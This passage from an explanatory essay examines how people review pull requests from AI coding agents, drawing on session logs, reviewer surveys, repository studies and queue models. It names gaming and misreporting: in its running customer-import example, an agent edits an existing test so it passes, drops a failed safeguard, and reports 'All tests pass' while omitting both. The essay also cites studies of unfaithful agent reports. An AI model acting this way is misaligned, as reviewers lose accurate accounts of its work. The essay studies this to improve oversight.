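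The operator can also leave out part of the record by accident. VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* describes a "Copy All" option for the whole conversation, including tool calls, and a "Copy Final Response" option for the text after the last tool call. If the operator pastes only the final response into a pull request, the reviewer gets the work report again. The editor's searchable history also contains less than the full conversation. VS Code's list of what it stores includes messages, file paths and references to commits, but not command output, so a search might miss the failed uniqueness rule unless the agent mentioned it in a message.

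### Ten lines for the customer import

If the raw log of the customer import has 620 entries, a layered record could look like this, with the last column linking to the log.

| Line | What the agent did | Result | Log entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the task | "Make the import skip duplicates" | 1 |
| 2 | Read the import code and its tests | Found no check for duplicates | 2–74 |
| 3 | Chose a uniqueness rule on e-mail addresses | None yet | 75 |
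| 4 | Ran the command to add the rule | **Failed: the customer table already contains duplicates** | 76–77 |
| 5 | Dropped the rule and chose a lookup in the import code | Left the old duplicates in place | 78 |
| 6 | Edited the import code | Skips an entry if the address exists | 79–611 |
| 7 | Read the old import test again | It requires three customers, duplicates included | 612 |
| 8 | Changed that test | It now requires two | 613 |
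| 9 | Ran the import tests | 4 passed; ran no other tests | 614–615 |
| 10 | Opened the pull request | "Duplicate customers are now skipped. All tests pass." | 616–620 |

From line 4, the reviewer learns that the uniqueness rule was dropped and that the table contains old duplicates, which neither the diff nor the report mentions. Line 5 shows that the agent worked around the problem, so the reviewer can ask the operator whether somebody could clean up the table and add the rule after all. Anyone who doubts line 4 can read the command and its error in entries 76 and 77.

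The record also helps with the tests, since line 9 contradicts the end of line 10. The agent never tried running two imports at once, so that case doesn't appear in the record.

The wording matters as much as the length. If line 4 read "Explored database options", all ten lines would still be true, but the reviewer would learn nothing about the old duplicates. The record would be no more useful than the bare mentions that Xu and colleagues added to agents' reports. A team could ask the agent to write the ten lines, but unless each line links to its log entries, they would be a longer work report with the usual faults. Detectors that compare reports with records also need those entries.

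### What the user studies measured

Zhao and colleagues tested whether people could find facts about a session faster in AgentGUI than in Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agent's logs. Eight participants each examined two runs, one in each interface, with four starting in each. In one run an agent had trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other it had refined the instructions for a model answering medical questions. Each run came with 14 or 15 questions about the agent's overall activity, its use of time, the files it produced, its commands, and errors.

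| | Hermes Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Participants were faster with AgentGUI on all five kinds of question, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, the use of time and the files produced. After a standard correction for testing five kinds at once, only the difference for the use of time would remain significant. One low score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for some of the gain in accuracy. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

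The quiz gave participants the questions and the location of the relevant information in each interface, so the study leaves out much of the searching a reviewer would have to do. Even so, answering all the questions took about 22 minutes per run in AgentGUI and 35 in the dashboard, which is a lot for someone with several pull requests waiting.

Suh and colleagues compared a workspace that had a chat panel and file viewer with the same workspace plus a canvas, which contained the decision tree and several ways to arrange the run's outputs. Fourteen researchers each supplied two research goals, and an agent worked on each goal for 84 minutes on average. The researchers then reviewed one run in each workspace, with 20 minutes for each. An average run contained about 22 directions the agent had put off and six it had ruled out. The chat transcript included all of these, but participants often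 failed to find them there.

Participants rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with the tree and 3.8 without it. Thirteen of the 14 also reported a lower workload with the tree, but three preferred the plain workspace for keeping track of where they were.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood a run. Suh and colleagues did not test whether that understanding was correct, and a neat tree could make someone confident in a wrong account. Some participants found the two workspaces about equally useful for judging substance, such as whether the findings addressed the research goal, and a merge decision depends on that kind of judgement.

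Six participants later used Atlas for about a week. One of them had believed from a chat summary that an experiment ran successfully, but saw in the tree that the agent had failed to obtain the intended data. A reviewer of the customer import would likewise need to trace a reassuring summary back to the step that contradicted it. This is a single case, and most of the six stayed in the chat and did not discover the other views of the outputs on their own.

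Within each study, both interfaces gave access to the same information, so much of the difference probably came from how the record was arranged. But both studies measured how well people understood a run, not the quality of merge decisions. The runs were research projects, and nobody had to accept or refuse a code change. The results are a good reason to build readable records, but they are very little evidence that reviewers who have them would approve fewer bad changes.

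### The path and the result

A clear account of the session may still be a poor guide to whether the code works. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate an agent's score on a large set of programming tasks from a small subset. They had a language model condense each past session into four fields: the task's goal, the code the agent explored, the edits it made, and the path it took. They compared these summaries with the patches the agents submitted.

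Their comparison used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For two agents working on the same task, they measured the distance between the two patches and between the two summaries. If a text reflects success or failure, a passing and a failing attempt should be further apart than two attempts with the same result:

Patches: 0.265 − (0.175 + 0.290) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.033

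Summaries: 0.158 − (0.143 + 0.163) ÷ 2 = 0.005

In each line, the first number is the average distance between a passing and a failing attempt, and the numbers in brackets are the distances between two passing attempts and between two failing attempts. The patches differed visibly by outcome, but the summaries hardly did. The summaries did preserve differences in what agents explored and how they proceeded, which the patches and test results alone would not show.

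Duan and colleagues told the summarising model not to infer whether the work was correct, which explains part of this result. A measure of distance between whole texts can also miss a short but decisive phrase, such as "failed" in line 4 of the customer-import record. A summary that reported test results might do better. Still, a reviewer shouldn't take a sensible-looking path as evidence of a working fix. In the customer import, the race condition is in the diff, and the record shows only how the code came to lack the protection the agent tried first.

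### Length, secrets and deletion

Whoever or whatever condenses 620 entries into ten lines has to choose which few to keep. A session in which the agent abandoned forty approaches would need either a longer record or a rule for grouping them. Atlas groups neighbouring ruled-out branches into a single tile and shows the individual reasons when the reader zooms in. This keeps the tree small but makes each rejection easier to overlook.

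Logs can also expose passwords, access keys or customer data that appear in commands and their output but not in the diff. VS Code looks for known patterns and secret values before it uploads a session, but warns that it might miss some secrets. When a tool stores records alongside the code, many people may be able to read them. Entire calls its own redaction "a safety net rather than a guarantee" and warns that anyone with access to a repository can read its checkpoints, which includes everyone if the repository is public.

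Entry 77, the most informative one from the customer import, has this problem. Some databases print the duplicated value when a uniqueness rule fails, so the entry could contain a real customer's e-mail address. A filter that looks for passwords and keys may well miss it. Removing the whole entry would protect the customer but destroy the evidence for line 4, so it is better to blank out only the address.

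Deletion creates a similar conflict. A link to a log in a commit message is useful in a later investigation or audit only if the log still exists. GitHub lets users archive Copilot's cloud sessions but not delete them, which keeps the evidence along with any secrets in it. Users can delete sessions that ran on their own computers, but according to GitHub, deleting the local files doesn't delete copies already synced to their account. Someone who finds a password in a log therefore has to remove both. A record in a repository's history is even harder to remove, because colleagues may already have copied the repository.

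Even a complete log may not explain a decision. Two of the researchers who used Atlas for a week looked for the reasoning behind the agent's choices and found only the sequence of steps. GitHub says its session logs show Copilot's "internal reasoning", but the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led it to act. In the customer import, the reviewer can rely on the failed command in line 4 more than on any explanation the agent gave for dropping the rule.

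## What reviewers say they need and what they do

Even a reviewer with a readable record will take some of the agent's claims on trust, because checking all of them would take too long. Trust is calibrated when the reviewer relies on an account as much as it deserves. In the customer import, the diff confirms that the code looks up each e-mail address, so the reviewer can rely on that claim completely. The claim "All tests pass" deserves very little trust until someone has seen which tests ran.

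Distrusting everything an agent writes would be badly calibrated too. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claims in about 63% of the reports they examined, and a reviewer who rechecks every sentence of those has less time for the others. So when reviewers say they trust agents less, we can't tell whether they trust them about the right amount without comparing their decisions with whether the code was correct. Most research on reviewers doesn't make this comparison.

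### One survey in two papers

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Both papers start from 261 responses, drop one for lack of consent and 21 as largely unfinished, count 47 respondents from the United States, and give the same ethics approval number. They almost certainly report different questions from one survey, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

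The team invited reviewers from projects that receive agent pull requests, developers from 182 other established open-source projects, and people on LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests and 49.4% had reviewed more than 40. In the main comparisons, each respondent answered the same question about human-written and AI-written pull requests, so differences between strict and lenient people cancel out. But the question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page, which may have prompted respondents to give a different answer about AI-written ones.

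### What it takes to approve

When respondents rated their initial trust in the code, 64.9% rated AI-written pull requests lower than human-written ones, 24.3% rated them the same and 10.9% higher. The typical drop was one step on a scale from very low to very high, and it was about as large among experienced reviewers as among newer ones.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial trust** | | |
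| High or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| **What most often suffices for approval** | | |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation from the author or operator | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What the reviewer does about a part that is probably right but that they can't verify in time** | | |
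| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

Chance could explain the differences for explanations and for asking another reviewer, but the other differences in what evidence suffices and in how reviewers handle doubt are too large for that. Still, 50.2% of respondents named the same sufficient evidence for both kinds of change. When asked directly, 61.1% said they need more evidence for AI-written changes, 27.6% said about the same, and 11.3% said less.

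Reviewers who hold to these standards would be more likely to judge the customer import correctly. Fewer of them would accept passing tests as enough, and reasoning through critical cases might lead them to consider two imports running at once. But this works only if they think of that case, and a reviewer who doesn't may feel just as sure of their decision.

Respondents selected about three ways of verifying complicated logic for both AI-written and human-written code, but the mix differed. For AI-written code, more of them run or inspect tests (65.0%, against 52.1%) and more rewrite part of the logic themselves to see whether it comes out the same (20.5%, against 11.1%). They use tests more for AI-written code but less often accept them as a sufficient reason to approve it. These findings are consistent, since a test can help a reviewer find faults without showing that there are none.

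Fewer respondents trace AI-written code in their heads (46.2%, against 56.4%), although more say that their own reasoning is enough. Perhaps they reason from what they see when they run the code. "Reasoning through all critical cases" may also be partly an ideal that respondents endorse more readily than they practise.

For human-written changes, 77.9% of respondents said the author's track record influences their initial trust. An agent has no comparable history in the project. For AI-written changes, 57.5% said they rely on the operator's expertise, and 32.3% on the AI tool's reputation. The operator can take responsibility for the code but may not be able to explain it. Half of respondents would ask for clarification of complicated logic in an AI-written change, compared with 70.9% for a human-written one.

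Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what makes approval harder, 158 said AI-written changes were harder to approve. Their most common reason was missing knowledge of the project (40.5%), ahead of code that looks right but isn't (29.1%). In the customer import, the shared e-mail addresses are an example of the first problem and the race condition is an example of the second.

### What reviewers want before they start

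In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues count accountable human engagement as part of reviewability, along with context, evidence and limited scope. By this definition, a pull request with a clear description, a small diff and good tests would still be less reviewable if nobody could answer questions about it. They use "reviewability debt" for the work left to the reviewer when any of these is lacking. The concept is their interpretation of the survey answers, and the survey did not measure how much time this work takes.

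Respondents also chose the material that would help them most if it came with the pull request.

| Material supplied in advance | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| A minimal reproduction of the problem, or a test written first | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Smaller pull requests in stages | 40.2% | 33.5% |
| Benchmarks or measurements | 18.8% | 21.8% |
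| A statement that "I can explain and maintain this change" | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| A named maintenance owner | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| A summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |

The survey asked respondents to choose two items, so a gain for one tends to come at the expense of another. Intent lost 22.6 points but is still the most popular choice for AI-written changes, and reviewers may want it as much as before. The two items that gained most both concern the person behind the change. The item for a named owner gained nothing, which suggests that respondents want someone to say they understand the code, and that a name alone would not be enough.

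The same concern appears among the reasons to stop a review and ask for more information. Unclear ownership would stop 14.6% of respondents on a human-written change and 29.3% on an AI-written one. The technical reasons hardly differ. Missing or weak tests would stop 47.7% and 46.9%, respectively, and logic they cannot confidently reason about would stop 44.8% and 46.4%.

Many respondents also want an AI-written change to pass CI or tests (66.5%) and to have a clear description (56.9%) before they begin reviewing it. The most common reason for putting off a review is a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%), followed by a very large, undivided change and missing tests for changed behaviour (51.0% each). Only 13.4% say they now review AI-written changes last.

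The customer import would probably meet most of these conditions. Its description is short and specific, its diff is small, and it includes a changed test. If the rest of the project's tests pass, CI will be green. The conditions protect reviewers from badly prepared work, but a change can meet all of them and still be wrong.

Reviewers' willingness to rely on CI depends heavily on the kind of change. The survey asked respondents how likely they would be to accept a revision without asking for more explanation if it had passed CI. For low-risk cleanup, 86.2% were likely or very likely to accept it from a person and 73.6% from an AI. For refactoring, which reorganises code and should not change its behaviour, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%, the largest gap among the eight kinds of change. For security-sensitive code, few were likely to accept either (8.4% and 5.4%). The question about AI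 revisions always came second and specified additional *human* explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

### Whether a better description changes the review

Reviewers' preferences are an imperfect guide to what helps. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) drew eight recommended elements from advice on writing descriptions, looked for them in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, and surveyed 64 developers. The developers most widely valued a statement of purpose and an explanation of the code. But the element that best predicted a merge and an active review was a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted, which the developers considered important in fewer pull requests.

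These are associations, and authors who ask for particular feedback may simply be better contributors. The pull requests come from a 2019 archive, before coding agents, so the finding may not carry over to descriptions that an agent writes. Still, asking for particular feedback takes little effort. The report on the customer import could have ended with "Please check whether two customers can share an e-mail address", which would have directed the reviewer to a question that can't be answered by running tests.

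There is less evidence about descriptions written by agents. According to Rahman and colleagues, Watanabe and colleagues found that coding agents differ systematically in how they write descriptions, and that features of the description are associated with how much reviewers engage and whether projects merge the change. The agents also write different code, so it is hard to tell how much the wording contributes. More engagement also wouldn't show that a description was true, and some of the descriptions that get a change merged fastest may oversell it.

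### What repositories record

If reviewers are stricter with agents, their GitHub comments should show some sign of it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, the collection that several earlier studies used. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests, comments only from AI systems for another 23%, and visible human participation in 15.9%.

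Nachuma and Zibran, who studied what appears to be the same set, found that projects had merged 71.5% of it. Even if projects had merged every pull request with visible human participation, most merges would have had none:

71.5% merged − 15.9% with visible human participation = at least 55.6% merged without it

People may still have read those changes, because Duma and colleagues count a silent approval as no review. The count also depends on what qualifies as participation. Peralta and colleagues found human comments on almost nine in ten closed agent pull requests. The projects they studied were more popular, but that alone probably can't explain such a large difference. The two teams may have counted different kinds of comment.

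The more useful comparison is with human-written pull requests in the same repositories.

| In the same repositories | Agent pull requests (9,616) | Human pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

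People took part about equally often, whoever wrote the code. What they wrote was different. On agent pull requests, a quarter of the human comments told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing style check. Leaving out those comments and commands to automated checks gives the number of remaining comments per pull request in which a person took part:

Agent pull requests: 4,164 comments ÷ 2,896 ≈ 1.4

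Human pull requests: 4,128 comments ÷ 1,718 ≈ 2.4

Part of the apparent gap in scrutiny between agents' code and people's comes from how Duma and colleagues sorted the comments. Their rules look for an agent's name next to a verb such as "fix". A reviewer who finds a fault by careful reading and writes "@copilot fix the empty-file case" has reviewed the code, but the rules would count the comment as an instruction. With the instructions put back, the averages are 2.0 comments for agents' code and 2.4 for people's. Those include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), and the comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the changes. It gives no support to the idea that people comment more on agents' code, and only weak support to the idea that they comment less.

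Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, seem to point the other way. They collected 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code from 300 projects and report that reviews of AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds. A round here is a comment, and the average for human-written code was 1.76:

1.76 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97 comments

That is about one extra comment for every five conversations. A person reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, and the agent's own replies count as rounds. In one of the longer examples, the agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. That exchange ran to 16 turns, but they don't amount to extra scrutiny.

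The reviewers' opening comments are more informative. Questions meant to clarify the context or the reason for something made up 31% of opening comments on human-written code, but 17% on AI-generated code. Suggestions that neither asked a question nor named a weakness rose from 11.7% to 32.6%. A language model assigned these labels, and they closely matched a person's labels on a sample. The shift also matches the survey, where respondents said they ask for clarification less often when an AI wrote the change. This habit could cause problems with the customer import, where the most important comment to make is a question about what "duplicate" means.

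Reviewers who do comment discuss more than whether the code works. Rahman and colleagues report that Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 agent pull requests into 12 themes, and that documentation, refactoring, style, testing and security came up frequently. METR's maintainers also cared about most of these after the tests had passed. But comments can't show what reviewers overlooked, or how many changes were merged without comment.

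### Experiments with an AI label

Repository studies compare different changes by different authors. In an experiment, researchers can show people the same code and vary only the stated author. Rahman and colleagues summarise three such experiments in *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

In the largest study, Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept a proposed code revision. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

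In the survey, almost half of respondents said they would stop and ask for more if they couldn't confidently reason about the logic. In the experiment, harder code led to more wrong approvals. This mismatch is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on reviewers' accounts of themselves. Both findings can be true if people often don't notice that they have failed to follow the code. They stop when they feel lost, but a plausible revision may never make them feel that way. The race condition in the customer import is an example, because each line is easy to read and the fault lies in what happens between two of them.

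In a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students checked and repaired code from a language model, but the researchers told only some of them that a model had written it. Knowing the source changed how the students inspected and repaired the code, increased some kinds of checking effort and improved their performance. In an older experiment, Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted those labelled as a machine's slightly less often, but the machine was an automated repair tool from before language models.

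The experiments measured different things, so their results don't really contradict each other. A label may make people look harder without changing whether they accept. The two smaller studies also used students, who may react differently from maintainers. The experiment with 385 developers found no supported effect. That doesn't prove the effect is zero, but it makes it unlikely that the word "AI" alone produces anything like the survey's jump from 19.4% to 43.9% who would block.

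### Why reviewers' answers and behaviour differ

Reviewers in the survey say they demand more from agents than from people, but the repositories show people taking part about equally often in reviews of agent and human pull requests. Most agent pull requests are merged without a visible human comment. The available figures can test some of the possible explanations.

One is that the survey and the repositories concern different people. The survey recruited many respondents from mature projects, including people who had posted review comments. Duma and colleagues' larger set includes many agent pull requests from repositories with no human-written ones in their comparison sample. Subtracting the shared repositories shows how much this matters:

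(5,350 − 2,896) ÷ (33,596 − 9,616) = 2,454 ÷ 23,980 ≈ 10%

Visible human participation was about 10% in those other repositories and 30% in the shared ones. Within the shared repositories, it barely differed between agent and human authors. The low overall figure of 15.9% is therefore poor evidence that reviewers neglect agents' work in particular. But the difference between the two groups of repositories doesn't explain why agents' work in the shared ones shows no sign of extra participation.

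Operators who merge their own agents' work could account for many of the silent merges. They have no reason to write comments to themselves and may have already tested the change, and the survey didn't ask about their situation. The many instructions to agents fit this explanation, since operators probably wrote some of them. But none of these studies separates pull requests that the operator merged from those that someone else did, so the share is unknown. Self-merging would also be less reassuring than an independent review. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more confident that it was secure.

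Lack of time is also a plausible explanation, since a reviewer may want to reason through every critical case but not have time. The survey can't test this because respondents ranked activities by how long they take but didn't report the minutes spent. If reviewers were short of time and gave agents' pull requests the lowest priority, people should take part in them less often than in colleagues' pull requests within the same project, but they don't. A shortage that affected both kinds equally would fit the figures, but it wouldn't explain the difference reviewers state between them.

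Respondents may also have exaggerated. People tend to describe themselves as careful, and the survey put the two kinds of change side by side, which encourages people to contrast them. Singh and colleagues gave different developers different labels, so nobody was asked to compare, and the contrast disappeared. This is the best evidence that respondents exaggerated, but it isn't decisive, because those developers judged a single revision. A real reviewer may know that a colleague has maintained the import code for six years and that the agent's operator has never opened it. Respondents also didn't judge agents more harshly on everything. They gave the same technical reasons to stop for both kinds of change, and their answer about asking fewer questions matches what Zhong and colleagues observed.

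Much of the strictness that respondents describe would also go unrecorded, because running the code, reading the tests and thinking through edge cases all happen outside GitHub. Blocking is more visible, but a blocked change can be fixed and merged later. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 68.37% of the agent pull requests that only people had reviewed, but this figure doesn't show whether reviewers first blocked many of them or almost none.

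The type of project and checks that leave no record probably explain most of the reviewers' silence, and the survey's design probably explains some of the strictness that respondents reported. A team can learn more about its own reviewers by having them write down what they checked. For the customer import, a reviewer could type "I ran two imports at once and got a duplicate" in ten seconds. That note gives the operator something to fix and shows the next reader that someone checked.

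## Reviewer time when many agents run in parallel

Typing "I ran two imports at once and got a duplicate" takes ten seconds, but setting up and running those imports takes much longer. Review capacity is the number of changes a person or team can review per day to the project's required standard. A reviewer who averages an hour per change and does nothing else in an eight-hour day has a capacity of eight changes. Most reviewers also write code and go to meetings, so their capacity is lower.

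The number of changes a reviewer can handle depends heavily on how thoroughly they review each one. Someone who approves changes after reading only their titles could get through 200 a day, so a team can appear to gain review capacity when it has only started reading less.

### Why waiting grows faster than volume

Suppose six changes a day arrive on average, at random times, for a reviewer who can finish eight. The capacity is sufficient, but sometimes four changes arrive within an hour, or one review takes all morning, and the rest have to wait. The reviewer can't prepare for this, because an hour with nothing to review can't be saved for later. The simplest standard model of a queue gives the average time from submission to finished review:

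average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) = 1 ÷ (8 − 6) = 0.5 days

| Arrivals per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a finished review | Average number of open changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 days | 1 |
| 6 | 75% | 0.5 days | 3 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 1 day | 7 |
| 7.5 | 94% | 2 days | 15 |
| 8 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When arrivals rise from 6 to 7.5 changes a day, a 25% increase, each change takes four times as long to get through waiting and review. The review itself still takes an hour, but the wait before it rises from 3 working hours to 15. At 10 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by two changes every day. After four working weeks, 40 changes are waiting, and clearing them would take a full week with no new arrivals.

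The model assumes that one reviewer takes changes in order, that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that nobody withdraws one. It also assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly an hour, the 15 hours of waiting would fall to 7.5. Agents' changes probably don't arrive independently, because an operator who starts a dozen sessions before lunch may submit a dozen changes in the afternoon, and this bunching makes waits longer. A reviewer with 15 open changes may also start to skim, which keeps the queue short but makes the reviews less thorough. The formula is therefore better for showing how delays grow than for predicting a particular team's delays.

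It also counts each change once, although many come back. If one review in five ends with a request for revisions, and the revised change rejoins the queue, six new changes a day create more than six reviews:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 7.5 reviews a day

Each round then takes two days, and the average change needs 1.25 rounds, so it spends 2.5 days in the queue instead of half a day. An agent that revises the code in ten minutes hardly shortens this, because the change spends almost all of that time waiting for the reviewer.

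### More code, little more finished software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for effects of this kind in 718 firms. The August 2026 version of their paper uses about 300 million work events from some 700,000 workers. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, recorded the events between January 2021 and March 2026.

Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopting firm with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. If output rose by 25% at the adopters and by 5% elsewhere, for example, they would attribute the difference of 20 points to adoption. This works only if output at the two groups would have changed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much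 longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The assumption would not hold for a firm that rushed to buy agents because it expected a busy year.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works, had smaller effects (12%, 9% and 5%), and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

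To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that firms marked as complete in Jira, a program for tracking work. Both counts rose slightly, but chance could explain the increases. The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. The predicted length of the average task didn't change, so firms probably weren't completing bigger tasks instead of more tasks.

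Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, which took longer, involved more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes this as the time from submission to merging, so it includes waiting and revising as well as reading.

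According to the same reports, the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. With little change in employment, the number of pull requests per reviewer would have gone up only slightly:

1.23 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.08

In the queue model, an 8% increase in volume can be enough to explain a 49% longer wait if reviewers have little spare capacity. If they were already busy 80% of the time, 8% more work would lengthen the average time by about 47%. Nobody has shown that they were that busy, and each pull request also needed more work than before, since reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often.

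Press accounts disagree on some details. TechRadar's opening summary puts the rise in comments per pull request at 49%, but the article itself and the other reports give 35%. UA.News reports that AI agents were responsible for 10.8% of all merge requests, whereas the French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that they did 10.8% of reviews. The French reading is more plausible, because both articles use the figure to show how much reviewing people still do. Figures also change between versions of the paper. The preliminary version that Jellyfish announced covered 500 companies and 100,000 engineers.

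Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total usage didn't grow. They estimate that AI can replace human effort only to a small extent, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding AI without adding human work produced nothing extra. This supports the idea of a human bottleneck, but review may be only part of it, because people also decide what to build, test it and release it.

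### A company that doubled its pull requests

A study of a single company can show how reviewers coped, which an average over hundreds of firms can't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

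Developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier work and with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase follows a company-wide trend. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

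The company's total volume grew more than the average volume per developer, reaching 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people who reviewed code grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Whether a reviewer can handle the increase depends on how busy they were before. In the queue model, going from three changes a day to six lengthens the average time to get a change reviewed from 0.2 days to 0.5, but going from four to eight creates a queue that never clears.

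The company avoided such a queue mainly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

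The later figures don't add up exactly because the published shares are rounded. Pull requests with a written human comment increased by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but it is hard to believe that none of the additional changes needed a comment. More likely, the reviewers had little more time for detailed reviews than before.

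He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Even with the shortcuts, the labelled ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The company had also begun to approve some pull requests automatically, which probably hides part of the delay.

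This is one enthusiastic company with many new repositories, and He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. Human review has also declined in places without such a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it. The rate dropped below 30% among contributors classed as "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they may work in projects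 where review is less common.

Official policy is often stricter. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 57% of organisations require a full manual review of all AI-generated code. A company with such a rule can't bypass its reviewers as openly as the one He and colleagues studied. If the volume of code grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, the company has to accept longer waits or quicker approvals, and quicker approvals would nominally satisfy the rule.

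### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts, which are new changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One might expect them to rise if thinner reviews were letting many bad changes through. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is poor evidence of quality because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

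The revert rate is better evidence, because a wave of changes that visibly broke the product would probably have raised it. He and colleagues therefore have reason to rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it.

The customer import could go a year without being reverted, even if every few weeks two imports overlapped and created a duplicate that a clerk had to delete by hand. Eventually a developer might add the uniqueness rule in a new pull request, which would count as a bug fix. Agents make this kind of fix more attractive than a revert because they can write it in minutes.

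At the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times as high, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could be repairs of old faults that nobody had time for before, or of new faults in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, but that check misses repairs by colleagues and faults that take longer to surface.

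Revert pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but their share of all pull requests fell because the total grew faster. Reporting only the share can hide this increase, which matters because customers are affected by the number of faults that reach them, however many good changes the company shipped that month.

### One person, several agents

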